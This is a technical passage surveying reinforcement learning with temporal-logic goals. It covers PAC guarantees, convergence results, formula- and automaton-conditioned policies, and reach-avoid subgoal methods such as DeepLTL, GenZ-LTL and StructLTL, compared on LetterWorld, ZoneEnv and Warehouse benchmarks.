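| Assume a lower bound on transition probabilities | Environments with rarer transitions | The agent probably stays dry forever almost as reliably as any policy could, if the bound is correct |
| Converge in the limit | Any limit on training time | With enough further training, the agent would stay dry as reliably as possible |
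| Let the temporal operators expire | The original formula | The agent is likely to stay dry until a random deadline |
| Start from a prior over environments | A guarantee for each environment | The agent is likely to stay dry if the prior is reasonable |

None of these claims implies that the agent will certainly stay dry. Even the best policy may have a low probability of satisfying the goal, and a PAC guarantee only compares the agent with that policy.

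### Fixed horizons and known probabilities

A fixed horizon helps because very rare transitions then matter too little to be worth learning. Suppose the goal in the pair of environments is to reach h within 1,000 steps, and p is one in a million. The best policy succeeds with probability 0.001, so choosing the wrong action lowers the probability of success by at most that much.

The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the number of samples needed in a finite environment as roughly proportional to SAH³/ε², where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the horizon, and ε is the allowed error. Doubling the horizon therefore takes about eight times as many samples. For a temporal goal, S also has to count the automaton's memory states.

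The guarantee also does not cover what happens after step H. A robot with a 1-in-100,000 risk of getting wet at each step has a 99% chance of staying dry for 1,000 steps, but less than a 0.01% chance of staying dry for a million.

Another option is to assume a known lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. If p is at least 0.001 in the pair of environments, then 6,905 steps are enough to identify the right action with probability 99.9%. Other assumptions also restore PAC guarantees, such as knowing which transitions are possible or how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.

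The assumption is hard to justify. The designer of a simulator may be able to read the smallest probability from its code, but samples alone can't establish it in a physical environment, as with Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield. Ashok and colleagues don't promise a particular ε in advance. For goals such as F depot, their algorithm runs for a set time, then reports a policy and the ε it can guarantee. In the worst case this ε is 1, which guarantees nothing.

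### Convergence without a deadline

An algorithm converges in the limit if, with probability 1, the values of its policies approach the best possible value as training continues. Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm does this for all LTL goals. In 2024, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* showed that one does, using its translation into average rewards. The algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, it uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail and every policy from some round on is optimal.

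Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, get a similar result by guessing the smallest transition probability. The result covers reachability goals, and LTL goals reduce to these in the product MDP. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that no transition is rarer than 1/2ᵏ, and uses the same number for ε and δ. The assumption is true from stage 10 on if the rarest transition has a probability of 0.001, and from stage 20 on if that probability is one in a million. Once ε is also smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, any policy within ε of the best is optimal.

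The learner doesn't have access to the rarest probability or the gap, so it can't determine when it has reached that stage. A developer who stops training after a billion steps may have an optimal policy, but can't use the theorem to confirm it.

Both methods are demanding because they estimate transition probabilities or solve many separate problems. In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) prove that a version of Q-learning without a discount converges. It stores one value and one visit count for each state-action pair. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is 8,000 numbers, while a full table of transition probabilities has 4 million. On a standard benchmark set, one variant found the optimal value every time, with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method.

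Their proof assumes that the agent can't put off the end of an episode forever. A robot that can wait in a corridor indefinitely violates this assumption. Merging all the states it can stay among into one state solves the problem, but requires knowing which transitions are possible. The two environments with g, h and q already satisfy the assumption, so the algorithm converges in both, although it can take arbitrarily long when p is small. Chang and Bansal think that a guarantee of convergence is close to the best one can hope for with temporal goals.

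### Operators that expire

Littman and colleagues instead change the logic to **geometric linear temporal logic** (GLTL), in which each temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring at every step. "Always dry" is satisfied if the operator expires before the robot gets wet, and "eventually at the depot" fails if the operator expires before the robot arrives.

If the operator expires with probability x per step and the robot gets wet with a small probability p per step, the satisfaction probability is about x / (x + p). With x = 0.001, the operator lasts 1,000 steps on average, and the two parking tiles score 1 and about 0.999. Under ordinary LTL they scored 1 and 0. A small error in the model now changes the score only slightly, as with discounted rewards.

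GLTL keeps some advantages of a formula over a simple penalty. Its memory records whether the agent has already touched something forbidden, so it produces the right policy in Littman and colleagues' small MDP, where no sensible penalty did. But like discounting, it gives distant violations little weight. With x = 0.001, a robot with a 1-in-100,000 risk of getting wet at each step scores 0.99, even though it eventually will. Littman and colleagues designed GLTL so that agents could learn approximately correct behaviour in finite time, but Yang and colleagues list its exact learnability as future work.

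### Beliefs about the environment

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, and updates it after every step. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) combines this with LTL goals by making both the current belief and the automaton's memory part of the state. To choose an action, the agent repeatedly samples an environment from its belief and simulates what might happen there, then picks the action with the best estimated outcome.

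In one task on a slippery 10 × 10 grid, the agent had to visit two targets in order while avoiding unsafe cells. The Bayesian agent succeeded 99.4% of the time after 75 training episodes, while an agent using an existing method that doesn't learn a model succeeded 96.8% of the time after 125. These results are experimental and have no PAC guarantee.

Hau and Abate also used the learned model to reduce violations during training on this task. If the model predicts too high a risk that the planned action will lead straight to an unsafe cell, the agent takes its second-best action instead. Over 40 episodes, this reduced the average number of violations by about 13%, from 21.5 to 18.7, though the reported spreads overlap. In the first 10 episodes it made no real difference (8.2 violations against 8.1), probably because the model was still poor.

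A belief can support a claim about G ¬wet, but the claim may depend heavily on the prior. Suppose a robot has made 1,000 moves without skidding, and every move has the same unknown probability of a skid. If the prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the probability of no skid in the next m moves is 1,001 / (1,001 + m). This is 91% for 100 moves and 50% for about 1,000, and it approaches zero as m grows. If the prior instead gives a 10% chance that skids are impossible and spreads the other 90% evenly as before, the robot would be about 99% certain after the same 1,000 moves that it will never skid.

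## Policies that take a whole formula as their goal

A robot trained to satisfy one formula on its product MDP has to train again if the operator changes the task. For target states, goal-conditioned learning avoids this by giving the policy the goal as an input, and the pair (z_g, R_g) allows the same for temporal goals. Here z_g is an embedding of the formula or its automaton, and R_g is a reward for satisfying the formula. A **formula-conditioned policy** is a single policy that takes a temporal-logic goal as input and acts on it without retraining. Each training episode starts with a formula drawn at random, and the aim is to maximize the average probability of satisfaction over the distribution of formulas.

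### Why formulas are harder to embed than positions

Formulas are harder to use as goals than target positions. A target position is a pair of coordinates that stays the same until the robot arrives, and nearby positions have similar coordinates. Formulas with similar meanings can look very different, the part left to satisfy can change as the robot acts, and there are infinitely many formulas.

With a single formula, the designer can number the memory states and let the agent learn what to do in each. This numbering doesn't carry over to other formulas, because memory state 3 might stand for "go to the depot" in one automaton and "failed" in another. Training also can't cover every formula. Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that any way of sampling goals from an infinite set favours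 some kinds over others.

The embedding also has to change during the episode. Once the robot has the parcel, the embedding of "parcel, then depot" should be like that of "depot". The designer can't add the right memory to the state in advance, because which past events matter depends on a goal that nobody has chosen yet.

Finally, goals that require similar behaviour should have similar embeddings, so that what the agent learns about one helps with the other. F parcel and F parcel ∧ F G charger both require a trip to the parcel tile, although the second formula is much longer. G wet and G ¬wet differ by one symbol but require opposite behaviour. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) adds that the embedding must require little computation, because the agent has to update it while acting.

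### Rewriting the formula after every observation

Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, give the policy whatever remains of the formula. After each observation, a program rewrites the formula by a procedure called **formula progression**. If σ is the set of propositions that are true now, the rules are:

- A proposition becomes "true" if it is in σ and "false" if it isn't.
- X φ becomes φ.
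- F φ becomes prog(φ) ∨ F φ, where prog(φ) is the result of applying these rules to φ.
- G φ becomes prog(φ) ∧ G φ.
- φ U ψ becomes prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

The connectives ¬, ∧ and ∨ stay where they are, and the program rewrites the parts they connect.

The delivery robot's goal is F(parcel ∧ F depot) ∧ G ¬wet. After the robot reaches the parcel tile, these rules leave F depot ∧ G ¬wet, and after it reaches the depot, they leave G ¬wet. These are the same remaining goals as in the robot's automaton, but the program never has to build the automaton.

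The agent gets a reward of 1 if the formula becomes "true" and −1 if it becomes "false", and either outcome ends the episode. Every other step gives 0. This works badly for the robot's goal because G ¬wet remains after the delivery, and no observation can turn it into "true". The robot therefore gets nothing for delivering the parcel and −1 if it touches the wet floor. If it might skid onto it on the way, its best policy is to stay at the start.

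The weaker goal ¬wet U (parcel ∧ (¬wet U depot)) works. At the parcel tile, the rule for U turns it into (¬wet U depot) ∨ (¬wet U (parcel ∧ (¬wet U depot))). This simplifies to ¬wet U depot, because the second option implies the first. At the depot, the formula becomes "true" and the robot gets its reward. In general, progression can signal success only for guarantee properties, which are goals that a finite history can complete. G F charger never becomes "true" or "false", so it gives no signal. For such goals, Vaezipoor and colleagues suggest giving a reward after a very large number of steps, such as a million.

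Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that, for goals that can be completed, a policy that sees only the current state and the remaining formula can earn as much discounted reward as one that remembers the whole history.

### From a syntax tree to a list of numbers

The policy is a neural network, so the formula has to become a list of numbers. LTL2Action starts from the syntax tree, in which each operator sits above the parts it applies to. In the tree for ¬*wet* U *depot*, U is at the top, with ¬ and *depot* below it and *wet* below ¬. Each node starts with a numeric code for its symbol. A graph neural network then repeatedly updates each node's numbers by combining them with those of the nodes directly below it. After enough rounds, the top node's numbers depend on the whole formula and serve as its embedding. The network uses different weights for the left and right sides of an operator, because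 "p until q" and "q until p" are different goals.

Vaezipoor and colleagues first train the encoder in an environment with a single state, where each action makes one proposition true and the agent learns to turn formulas into "true" in as few steps as possible. They then use the encoder in the real environment, so that the agent doesn't have to learn what formulas mean and how to move around at the same time.

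They tested this mainly in LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid containing 12 letters, each on two squares. In one family of tasks, the agent had to visit letters in a given order while avoiding others, and the letters to avoid changed as it made progress. The family contains over 970 million tasks, so nearly every test formula was new to the agent. The table gives the average reward per episode, out of a maximum of 1.

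| Method | Tasks like those in training | Sequences up to twice as long | Three parallel sequences instead of at most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax tree, progression, encoder trained first | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Formula read symbol by symbol, progression | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Formula read symbol by symbol, no progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |

Without progression, the agent received the original formula throughout and had to track its own progress with a recurrent network, which it did poorly. The syntax tree helped most on longer sequences.

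Researchers are still developing this kind of encoder. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also converts formulas into graphs. It argues that numbered automaton states are poorly suited to learning and that a plain sequence of symbols loses the formula's structure.

### Embedding automata

Yalcinkaya and colleagues embed the automaton instead of the formula. Each goal is a set of finite automata, and the agent has to bring all of them to an accepting state. Finite automata can express some goals that LTL can't, such as "toggle the light switch an even number of times". Keeping the automata separate also saves space, since five automata with 10 states each have 50 states in total, while a single automaton combining them could need 100,000.

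A graph neural network processes each automaton's memory states and transitions, then combines the results in an "and" node. After each observation, a program moves every automaton to its next memory state and deletes the states the agent can no longer reach. The embedding therefore reflects only what remains of the goal.

Every move between two memory states is a small reach-avoid problem. To get from *fetch* to *deliver*, for example, the delivery robot has to reach the parcel tile and avoid the wet floor. To create training goals, Yalcinkaya and colleagues generate random chains of such problems and then redirect a few transitions at random, which adds shortcuts and setbacks. They call the results reach-avoid derived (RAD) automata. As in LTL2Action, they first train the encoder in an environment with a single state.

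In LetterWorld, agents that skipped this pretraining stage barely learned anything, while agents with a pretrained, frozen encoder satisfied over 95% of the sampled goals. The encoder had trained on sets of at most five automata, each with up to 10 memory states, but in its one-state environment it also handled sets of 10 automata almost perfectly. On the kinds of task that Vaezipoor and colleagues had used, a policy trained only on RAD automata did about as well as policies trained on those tasks, and sometimes better. As intended, advancing a goal by one step, or merging two of its automata into one, changed the embedding only slightly.

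A policy can do well on sampled goals even if its encoder gives two different goals the same embedding, which forces the policy to treat them alike. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with bisimulation. Two automata are bisimilar if they accept and reject the same sequences of observations, and so represent the same task. The paper's training method makes the distance between two embeddings reflect how differently the automata behave, so that only bisimilar automata share an embedding. If the encoder has enough capacity, the best policy that receives embeddings is then as good as the best policy that receives the automata themselves.

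The same paper proves a PAC guarantee for learning all the goals in a finite set of automata. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' theorem because the objective is a discounted reward, not the satisfaction probability. But the number of samples may grow with the number of automata. With five possible observations, three ordinary memory states, one accepting state and one rejecting state, there are 5¹⁵ ways to fill in the transitions, or about 30 billion, although some describe the same task.

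These embeddings can't represent goals that never finish, such as G F charger, because a finite automaton has to accept after finitely many steps.

### Labelling memory states with what remains to be done

Abate and colleagues' method, SemLTL, covers all of LTL. It uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which it builds with a translation that labels every memory state with formulas.

Each label has up to two parts. The main formula is the remaining goal, updated by progression as in LTL2Action. The second part, the breakpoint formula, tracks goals that recur. For G F charger, the main formula never changes, but the breakpoint formula starts as F charger and becomes "true" when the robot reaches the charger. The automaton then registers an accepting visit and resets the breakpoint formula to F charger. The agent gets a reward for each accepting visit, so it can learn even though the goal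 is never complete.

The current label and the latest observation determine the label of the next memory state, so the program can build each state when the agent reaches it.

SemLTL computes most of the embedding from the labels by fixed rules. One measure is **trueness**, a rough estimate of how easy a formula is to satisfy. It treats each temporal part of the formula as an independent coin toss and gives the share of outcomes that make the whole formula true. F depot ∧ G ¬wet has two parts that must both hold, so its trueness is 0.25, while G ¬wet alone has a trueness of 0.5. For each possible observation, the embedding records how much the trueness would change:

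| Observation while carrying the parcel | What would remain | Change in trueness |
|---|---|---|
| depot | G ¬wet | +0.25 |
| wet | false | −0.25 |
| charger | F depot ∧ G ¬wet | 0 |

Trueness can be badly wrong because the parts of a formula aren't independent. F wet ∧ G ¬wet also scores 0.25, although nothing can satisfy it.

These numbers account for only the next observation. Another set of features records, for each pair of propositions, how much the second will matter once the first has come true. For F parcel ∧ F G charger, the value for *parcel* followed by *charger* is 1, because every way of satisfying the rest of the goal involves the charger. Abate and colleagues tested these features in a small grid where the agent chose between two one-way conveyor belts. Both led to a parcel, but only one led to the tool the agent needed afterwards. Without the look-ahead features, the agent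 succeeded half the time. With them, it learned to choose the correct belt.

Their main experiments used LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, in which a simulated robot drives among coloured zones on a plane. They compared SemLTL with LTL2Action and with DeepLTL, a 2025 method that builds the whole automaton and searches it for sequences of observations to reach and avoid. The table gives success rates on goals that can be completed, averaged over five training runs. "Timed out" means the method had not chosen its first action after 600 seconds.

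| Environment and goals | Memory states in the full automaton | Built by SemLTL | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, small goals | 9 | 4.1 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| LetterWorld, changing things to avoid | 233 | 5.4 | 0.57 | timed out | 0.99 |
| LetterWorld, one thing to avoid throughout | 1,072 | 6.8 | 0.12 | timed out | 0.91 |
| LetterWorld, responses to triggers | 300 | 2.8 | 0.74 | timed out | 1.00 |
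| ZoneEnv, small goals | 9 | 3.4 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| ZoneEnv, changing things to avoid | 83 | 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| ZoneEnv, one thing to avoid throughout | 1,162 | 6.7 | 0.39 | timed out | 0.79 |

DeepLTL did slightly better than SemLTL on the ZoneEnv goals it could process. It times out on larger automata because it examines every path without loops, and a fully connected automaton with 10 memory states can have nearly 10 million such paths. LTL2Action tracks the same remaining formula as SemLTL on these goals, so Abate and colleagues attribute the performance gap between them to the embedding.

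LTL2Action can't attempt goals that never finish. SemLTL averaged 2,503 accepting visits per run and DeepLTL averaged 914 on goals that required reaching several zones in order and then staying in one permanently, with large differences between training runs. Abate and colleagues trained SemLTL with an ordinary fixed discount, which they found gave a better training signal than eventual discounting and similar schemes, although those have better theoretical guarantees.

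A later test, by a different group that included some of the same people, was less favourable. Jackermeier and colleagues reimplemented both methods for their benchmark suite and trained each ten times. SemLTL satisfied 79% of the completable goals in LetterWorld and 83% in ZoneEnv, while LTL2Action satisfied 42% and 43%. SemLTL succeeded only 67.5% of the time in a version of ZoneEnv where entering a purple zone removes all the green ones, so the agent has to avoid purple zones if it will need a green one later. SemLTL's input covers the whole goal, but its policy still has to learn to use the part about later steps.

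### What a sufficiently general policy must have learned

None of these policies receives a model of its environment. They learn by trial and error which actions work for which formulas. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if a policy is good enough at enough goals, someone who can only query it can still work out such a model, in the form of the environment's transition probabilities.

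The goals in the theorem are sequences of "now", "next" or "eventually" steps, such as "eventually reach the depot, and in the next step be on the parcel tile". A goal can also be a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth at most n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable.

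Let p be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The theorem states that the policy determines an estimate p̂ with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't act at random. Every state must be reachable from every other, which excludes an environment where the robot can fall down a stairwell and never get out.

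The proof works by giving the agent dilemmas. Suppose an outsider wants to know how often the delivery robot skids when it drives up from the depot, and the true probability is 0.1. The outsider sets a goal with two options:

- Stay put on the first step, and then skid at most k times in the next 100 departures from the depot.
- Move right on the first step, and then skid more than k times in the next 100 departures.

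The robot can't influence how often it skids, so it can only pick the likelier option, and its first action shows which one it picked. For k = 9, the first option has a probability of 0.45 and the second 0.55, so an ideal agent moves right. For k = 10, the probabilities are 0.58 and 0.42, so it stays put. The switch at 10 out of 100 gives an estimate of about 0.1 for the probability of skidding. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the error in this estimate depends on δ.

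Each departure takes two steps of the sequence and the first action takes one, so this goal has depth 201. The error bound is then 0.03 for a perfect agent and 0.042 for one with a failure rate of 0.5. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have learned an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences.

Goals about only the next state don't have this consequence. For those, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state, not how likely that is. If all actions in a state have the same effects, any choice is optimal whether the chance of a skid is 0.01 or 0.99, so we can't infer that chance from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every one-step goal without placing any limits on the transition probabilities.

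Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the extraction procedure in one randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000 steps. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, they had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour, but not that agents like LTL2Action acquire one.

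The theorem also requires much more than those agents have demonstrated. The goal about 100 departures, written out in full, lists all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of skids and safe moves, whereas Vaezipoor and colleagues tested formulas of up to 210 symbols. Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that simpler goals, with a choice between just two sequences, are enough. Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that can't observe the full state and to agents that act at random, though the latter need a failure rate below 0.5.

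A model that satisfies the bound can still omit rare events. If the probability of a skid is 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about 0.003, so the model's estimate of that probability could be zero. An agent could meet the theorem's standard without having learned that skids happen, and a single skid during a long run is enough to violate G ¬wet.

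## Policies that break a formula into reach-avoid subgoals

LTL2Action, the automaton embeddings and SemLTL all give the policy an encoding of the whole remaining formula, and the policy has to learn what that encoding requires it to do. But each path to an accepting memory state in the automaton already lists steps that would satisfy the formula, so a program can extract the steps and leave the policy to carry them out. Each step is a **reach-avoid subgoal**, which specifies something to reach and things to avoid on the way.

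### From an accepting path to subgoals

To satisfy F(parcel ∧ F depot) ∧ G ¬wet, the delivery robot has to move its automaton from *fetch* to *deliver* to *done* and then keep it there. In each memory state, the robot has to reach an observation that continues along this path and avoid any that lead off it.

| Memory state | Reach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| *fetch* | parcel | wet |
| *deliver* | depot | wet |
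| *done* | any dry tile, at every step | wet |

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) finds such paths with a depth-first search. The search starts from the current memory state and follows transitions through an accepting memory state until it returns to a memory state already on the path. The result is a finite stretch followed by a loop that the agent can repeat forever. For G F parcel ∧ G F charger ∧ G ¬wet, one path alternates between the subgoals parcel and charger, with the wet floor to avoid throughout.

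Many formulas can be satisfied along more than one path. For example, the robot can satisfy F parcel ∧ F charger by visiting either tile first. Under Jackermeier and Abate's definition, the charger is something to avoid on the path that starts with the parcel, because an early visit would move the automaton onto the other path. This can be too strict, since the early visit does no harm. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) presents StructLTL, a later method that avoids only observations that make the formula impossible to satisfy or that undo progress along the path.

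### GCRL-LTL, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL

GCRL-LTL (2023) makes the least use of the formula during training. Its policy learns to reach single targets, like an ordinary goal-conditioned agent. When given a formula, a planner uses a heuristic to search the automaton for a good sequence of targets, then passes them to the policy.

DeepLTL gives its policy the whole sequence of subgoals, cut off after a few repetitions of the loop. One neural network encodes the observations to reach and avoid at each step, and a recurrent network combines the steps into a single embedding. The policy trains on random sequences, so the designer doesn't have to choose a distribution of formulas. At test time, a program extracts all the sequences for the current memory state. The agent follows the one with the highest estimated value until the memory state changes, then chooses again. For example, if the agent may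 go to either a green or a yellow zone but must never touch a blue one, it can choose whichever is safer to reach from where it is.

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue in *One Subgoal at a Time* that a policy trained on short sequences of subgoals may fail on longer ones. Their method, GenZ-LTL, gives the policy only the current subgoal, so a formula of any length can consist of subgoals that the policy has practised. In training, the agent gets a random subgoal, earns a reward of 1 for completing it, and then gets another. Touching something it should avoid ends the episode.

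GenZ-LTL also treats avoidance as a hard constraint, using the kind of state-wise constraint and state-dependent multiplier that Yu and colleagues introduced. Guo and colleagues do this because touching a forbidden zone makes the formula impossible to satisfy, so no later progress can compensate for it.

GenZ-LTL also simplifies the policy's input, a step called observation reduction. With n propositions, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations that could be true at once, and encoding a subgoal directly takes n + 2ⁿ bits, or 20 bits for four colours and 1,034 for ten. But once the subgoal is fixed, the policy only needs input showing which zones to reach and which to avoid. In ZoneEnv, the robot has a set of distance readings for each zone colour. GenZ-LTL replaces these with two sets: one for the zone to reach, and one that gives the distance in each direction to the nearest zone to avoid. The policy's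 input then no longer distinguishes "reach green, avoid blue" from "reach yellow, avoid magenta".

| Method | What the policy receives | Explicit safety constraint | How the agent chooses among paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL | One target | no | A planner's heuristic |
| DeepLTL | The whole sequence of subgoals | no | The estimated value of each sequence |
| GenZ-LTL | The current subgoal | yes | The estimated value and safety of each possible next subgoal |

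Some subgoals are impossible in a particular environment, and the automaton doesn't show which. For example, ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta) lets the robot finish either where blue and green zones overlap or in a magenta zone. If no blue and green zones overlap, only magenta is possible. Guo and colleagues placed the blue and green zones closer to the robot, so the value estimates were usually higher for the impossible option, and agents using the other methods got stuck.

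In GenZ-LTL, a subgoal times out once the agent has spent somewhat longer on it than any subgoal took at the end of training. The agent then switches to the best remaining alternative. It can still try to satisfy the formula because it avoided everything forbidden during the failed attempt.

### Results in two small worlds

Guo and colleagues tested the methods in two very small environments, LetterWorld and ZoneEnv. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid, and a run lasts at most 75 steps. ZoneEnv is a walled plane with two zones in each of four colours, so there are only four propositions, and a run lasts at most 1,000 steps. Training GenZ-LTL took about three hours on one graphics card. The agents also received perfectly accurate labels.

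The table gives average success rates on formulas that the agent can complete. Each result comes from five training runs, with 100 test trajectories for each formula in each run. "RAD" is the method that embeds reach-avoid derived automata.

| Formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | RAD | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, easier | 62% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 98% |
| LetterWorld, harder | 24% | 65% | 82% | 76% | 95% |
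| ZoneEnv, easier | 57% | 88% | 94% | 91% | 99% |
| ZoneEnv, harder | 12% | 70% | 70% | 87% | 98% |

The harder formulas have longer sequences and more things to avoid. GenZ-LTL's success rate hardly changes on them, as expected if it handles only one subgoal at a time. On the harder ZoneEnv formulas, DeepLTL broke a rule in only 3% of runs and RAD in almost none, so most of their failures were runs that ended before the robot had finished. These results therefore reflect the ability to complete long tasks more than safety.

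Differences in safety mattered more in longer runs. One formula required the robot to keep returning to both blue and green zones and never touch yellow or magenta ones. Over 10,000 steps, ten times the length of a training episode, GenZ-LTL touched a forbidden zone in 7% of runs, compared with 39% for DeepLTL and 37% for GCRL-LTL. It also completed about 55 rounds per run, while the other two completed about 30.

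A violation rate of 7% over 10,000 steps is still far from satisfying "never". If the risk stayed constant, the chance of completing 100,000 steps without a violation would be 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. For DeepLTL it would be below 1%.

### What the constraint and the simpler observations contribute

To separate the effects of the constraint and the observation reduction, Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with DeepLTL and with a version of GenZ-LTL without the reduction. They placed the forbidden zone between the robot and its target. The version without the reduction was already safer than DeepLTL, which they attribute to the constraint. Adding the reduction improved performance further, which they attribute to the policy's much smaller input.

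This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because GenZ-LTL without the reduction also differs from DeepLTL in receiving one subgoal at a time. Replacing the constraint with an ordinary penalty and leaving everything else unchanged would have been a cleaner test.

The evidence about the reduction is clearer. Jackermeier and colleagues ran GenZ-LTL with and without it in a variant of ZoneEnv. On five formulas that didn't require planning ahead, removing it lowered the average success rate from 96% to 91%. The effect was much larger when the robot had to reach a red zone and stay there, with the average number of accepting visits in 1,000 steps falling from 412 to 43.

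### The cost of pursuing one subgoal at a time

Abate and colleagues object that an agent which pursues only its current subgoal can make a choice that hurts it later. Their example is a warehouse robot with the task "approach shelf, then pick up hammer". If the robot considers only the first part, it can't tell which shelf to approach and may go to one without a hammer.

The exact method of So and colleagues avoids this by requiring that the robot can still complete the rest of the task at the end of each stage. The warehouse robot's first target would then be "at a shelf from which it can get a hammer". GenZ-LTL only requires the robot to be at a shelf.

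The same omission can affect safety. Suppose a robot has to reach A, and then reach B without entering C. The first subgoal doesn't require avoiding C, so the robot may arrive at A too fast to stop before entering C. It has then satisfied the first subgoal's constraint but is outside the feasible set for the second.

Guo and colleagues accept that their method is short-sighted. It reports failure when the agent runs out of subgoals to try, even though a different order might have worked. An agent that can restart in the same environment could try the possible sequences one by one. Their main reply is that the method still did better on unfamiliar formulas than methods that look further ahead. They suspect that many formulas are hard to follow mainly because propositions can combine in so many ways, rather than because of the formulas' structure.

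Their test worlds make this reply easier to defend, however, because visiting one place in LetterWorld or ZoneEnv never makes another unavailable, so a poor choice mostly wastes time. Even there, DeepLTL took fewer steps on the easier ZoneEnv formulas, averaging 220 in its successful runs compared with 255 for GenZ-LTL.

Jackermeier and colleagues tested the objection in the ZoneEnv variant where entering a purple zone removes all the green ones, so an agent that has to visit both colors must visit green first. The formula doesn't include this rule, so both orders are equally good in the automaton.

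| Formula | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| F purple ∧ F green | 51% | 90% | 95% |
| F((purple ∨ red) ∧ F green) | 49% | 77% | 95% |
| (¬red U (yellow ∧ F green)) ∧ F purple | 25% | 58% | 84% |
| F purple ∧ F(red ∧ F(yellow ∧ (¬red U green))) | 13% | 47% | 81% |

On the simplest formula, GenZ-LTL did about as well as choosing at random between the two possible first colours. DeepLTL and StructLTL also receive the later subgoals, and had learned during training that purple followed by green doesn't work.

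On the five formulas where the order didn't matter in this way, GenZ-LTL and StructLTL both succeeded about 96% of the time, and GenZ-LTL was faster. Pursuing one subgoal at a time therefore seems reasonable when the designer knows that the subgoals don't interfere with each other.

### Subgoals as Boolean formulas

StructLTL also changes how the policy receives each subgoal. DeepLTL lists every combination of true propositions that would complete a step. For the delivery robot's first step, the list is {parcel} and {parcel, stop}, because the stop signal may be off or on. StructLTL instead uses a standard algorithm from circuit design to find the shortest equivalent Boolean formula, which here is *parcel*. The difference in length grows with the number of propositions. The formula also lets the policy use what it has learned about *a* and *b* separately when it has to achieve *a* ∧ *b*.

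The policy looks ahead using an attention mechanism, a part of the network that learns how much weight to give each later subgoal when interpreting the current one. A built-in penalty reduces the weight of distant subgoals. Jackermeier and colleagues also trained a version that received only the first subgoal. It learned quickly at first but levelled off below the full method's performance. Since the rest of the method stayed the same, this is more direct evidence about short-sightedness than a comparison between different methods.

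Jackermeier and colleagues built a second environment, Warehouse, in which several propositions are often true at once. A simulated robot carries crates and vases between three fixed regions, and five propositions describe what it is carrying and which region it is in. GenZ-LTL's observation reduction doesn't work here because it requires the same kind of sensor for every proposition and a rule for merging the readings of the things to avoid, so they ran GenZ-LTL without it.

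Over ten formulas that the agent could complete, StructLTL succeeded in 93% of runs on average, DeepLTL in 77%, GenZ-LTL in 75% and LTL2Action in 41%. The differences were largest on tasks with complicated conditions. For example, when the task was to pick up a crate and put it down in region B without putting it down anywhere else first, StructLTL succeeded in 95% of runs, DeepLTL in 67% and GenZ-LTL in 6%. But GenZ-LTL did better than StructLTL, with 93% against 80%, on a task that required visiting three regions in order and not picking anything up before reaching the first.

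In another test, the agents trained on combinations of at most two propositions and then had to make three true at once. For example, they had to carry a crate and a vase into region A together and put both down there. StructLTL succeeded in 96% of runs, GenZ-LTL in 59% and DeepLTL in 4%.

### Using subgoals to learn a single formula

Subgoals can also help an agent that has only one formula to learn, because they let it use hindsight relabelling, which works only for goals that a single state can satisfy. A single state can satisfy each step of "parcel, then depot", but not the whole sequence.

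*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses this to apply relabelling to temporal goals. For each memory state, the method (ACQL) extracts a list of subgoals and a safety condition that rules out every transition to a dead end. The agent receives the current subgoals as part of its state, so the algorithm can relabel a failed attempt with a place the agent did reach.

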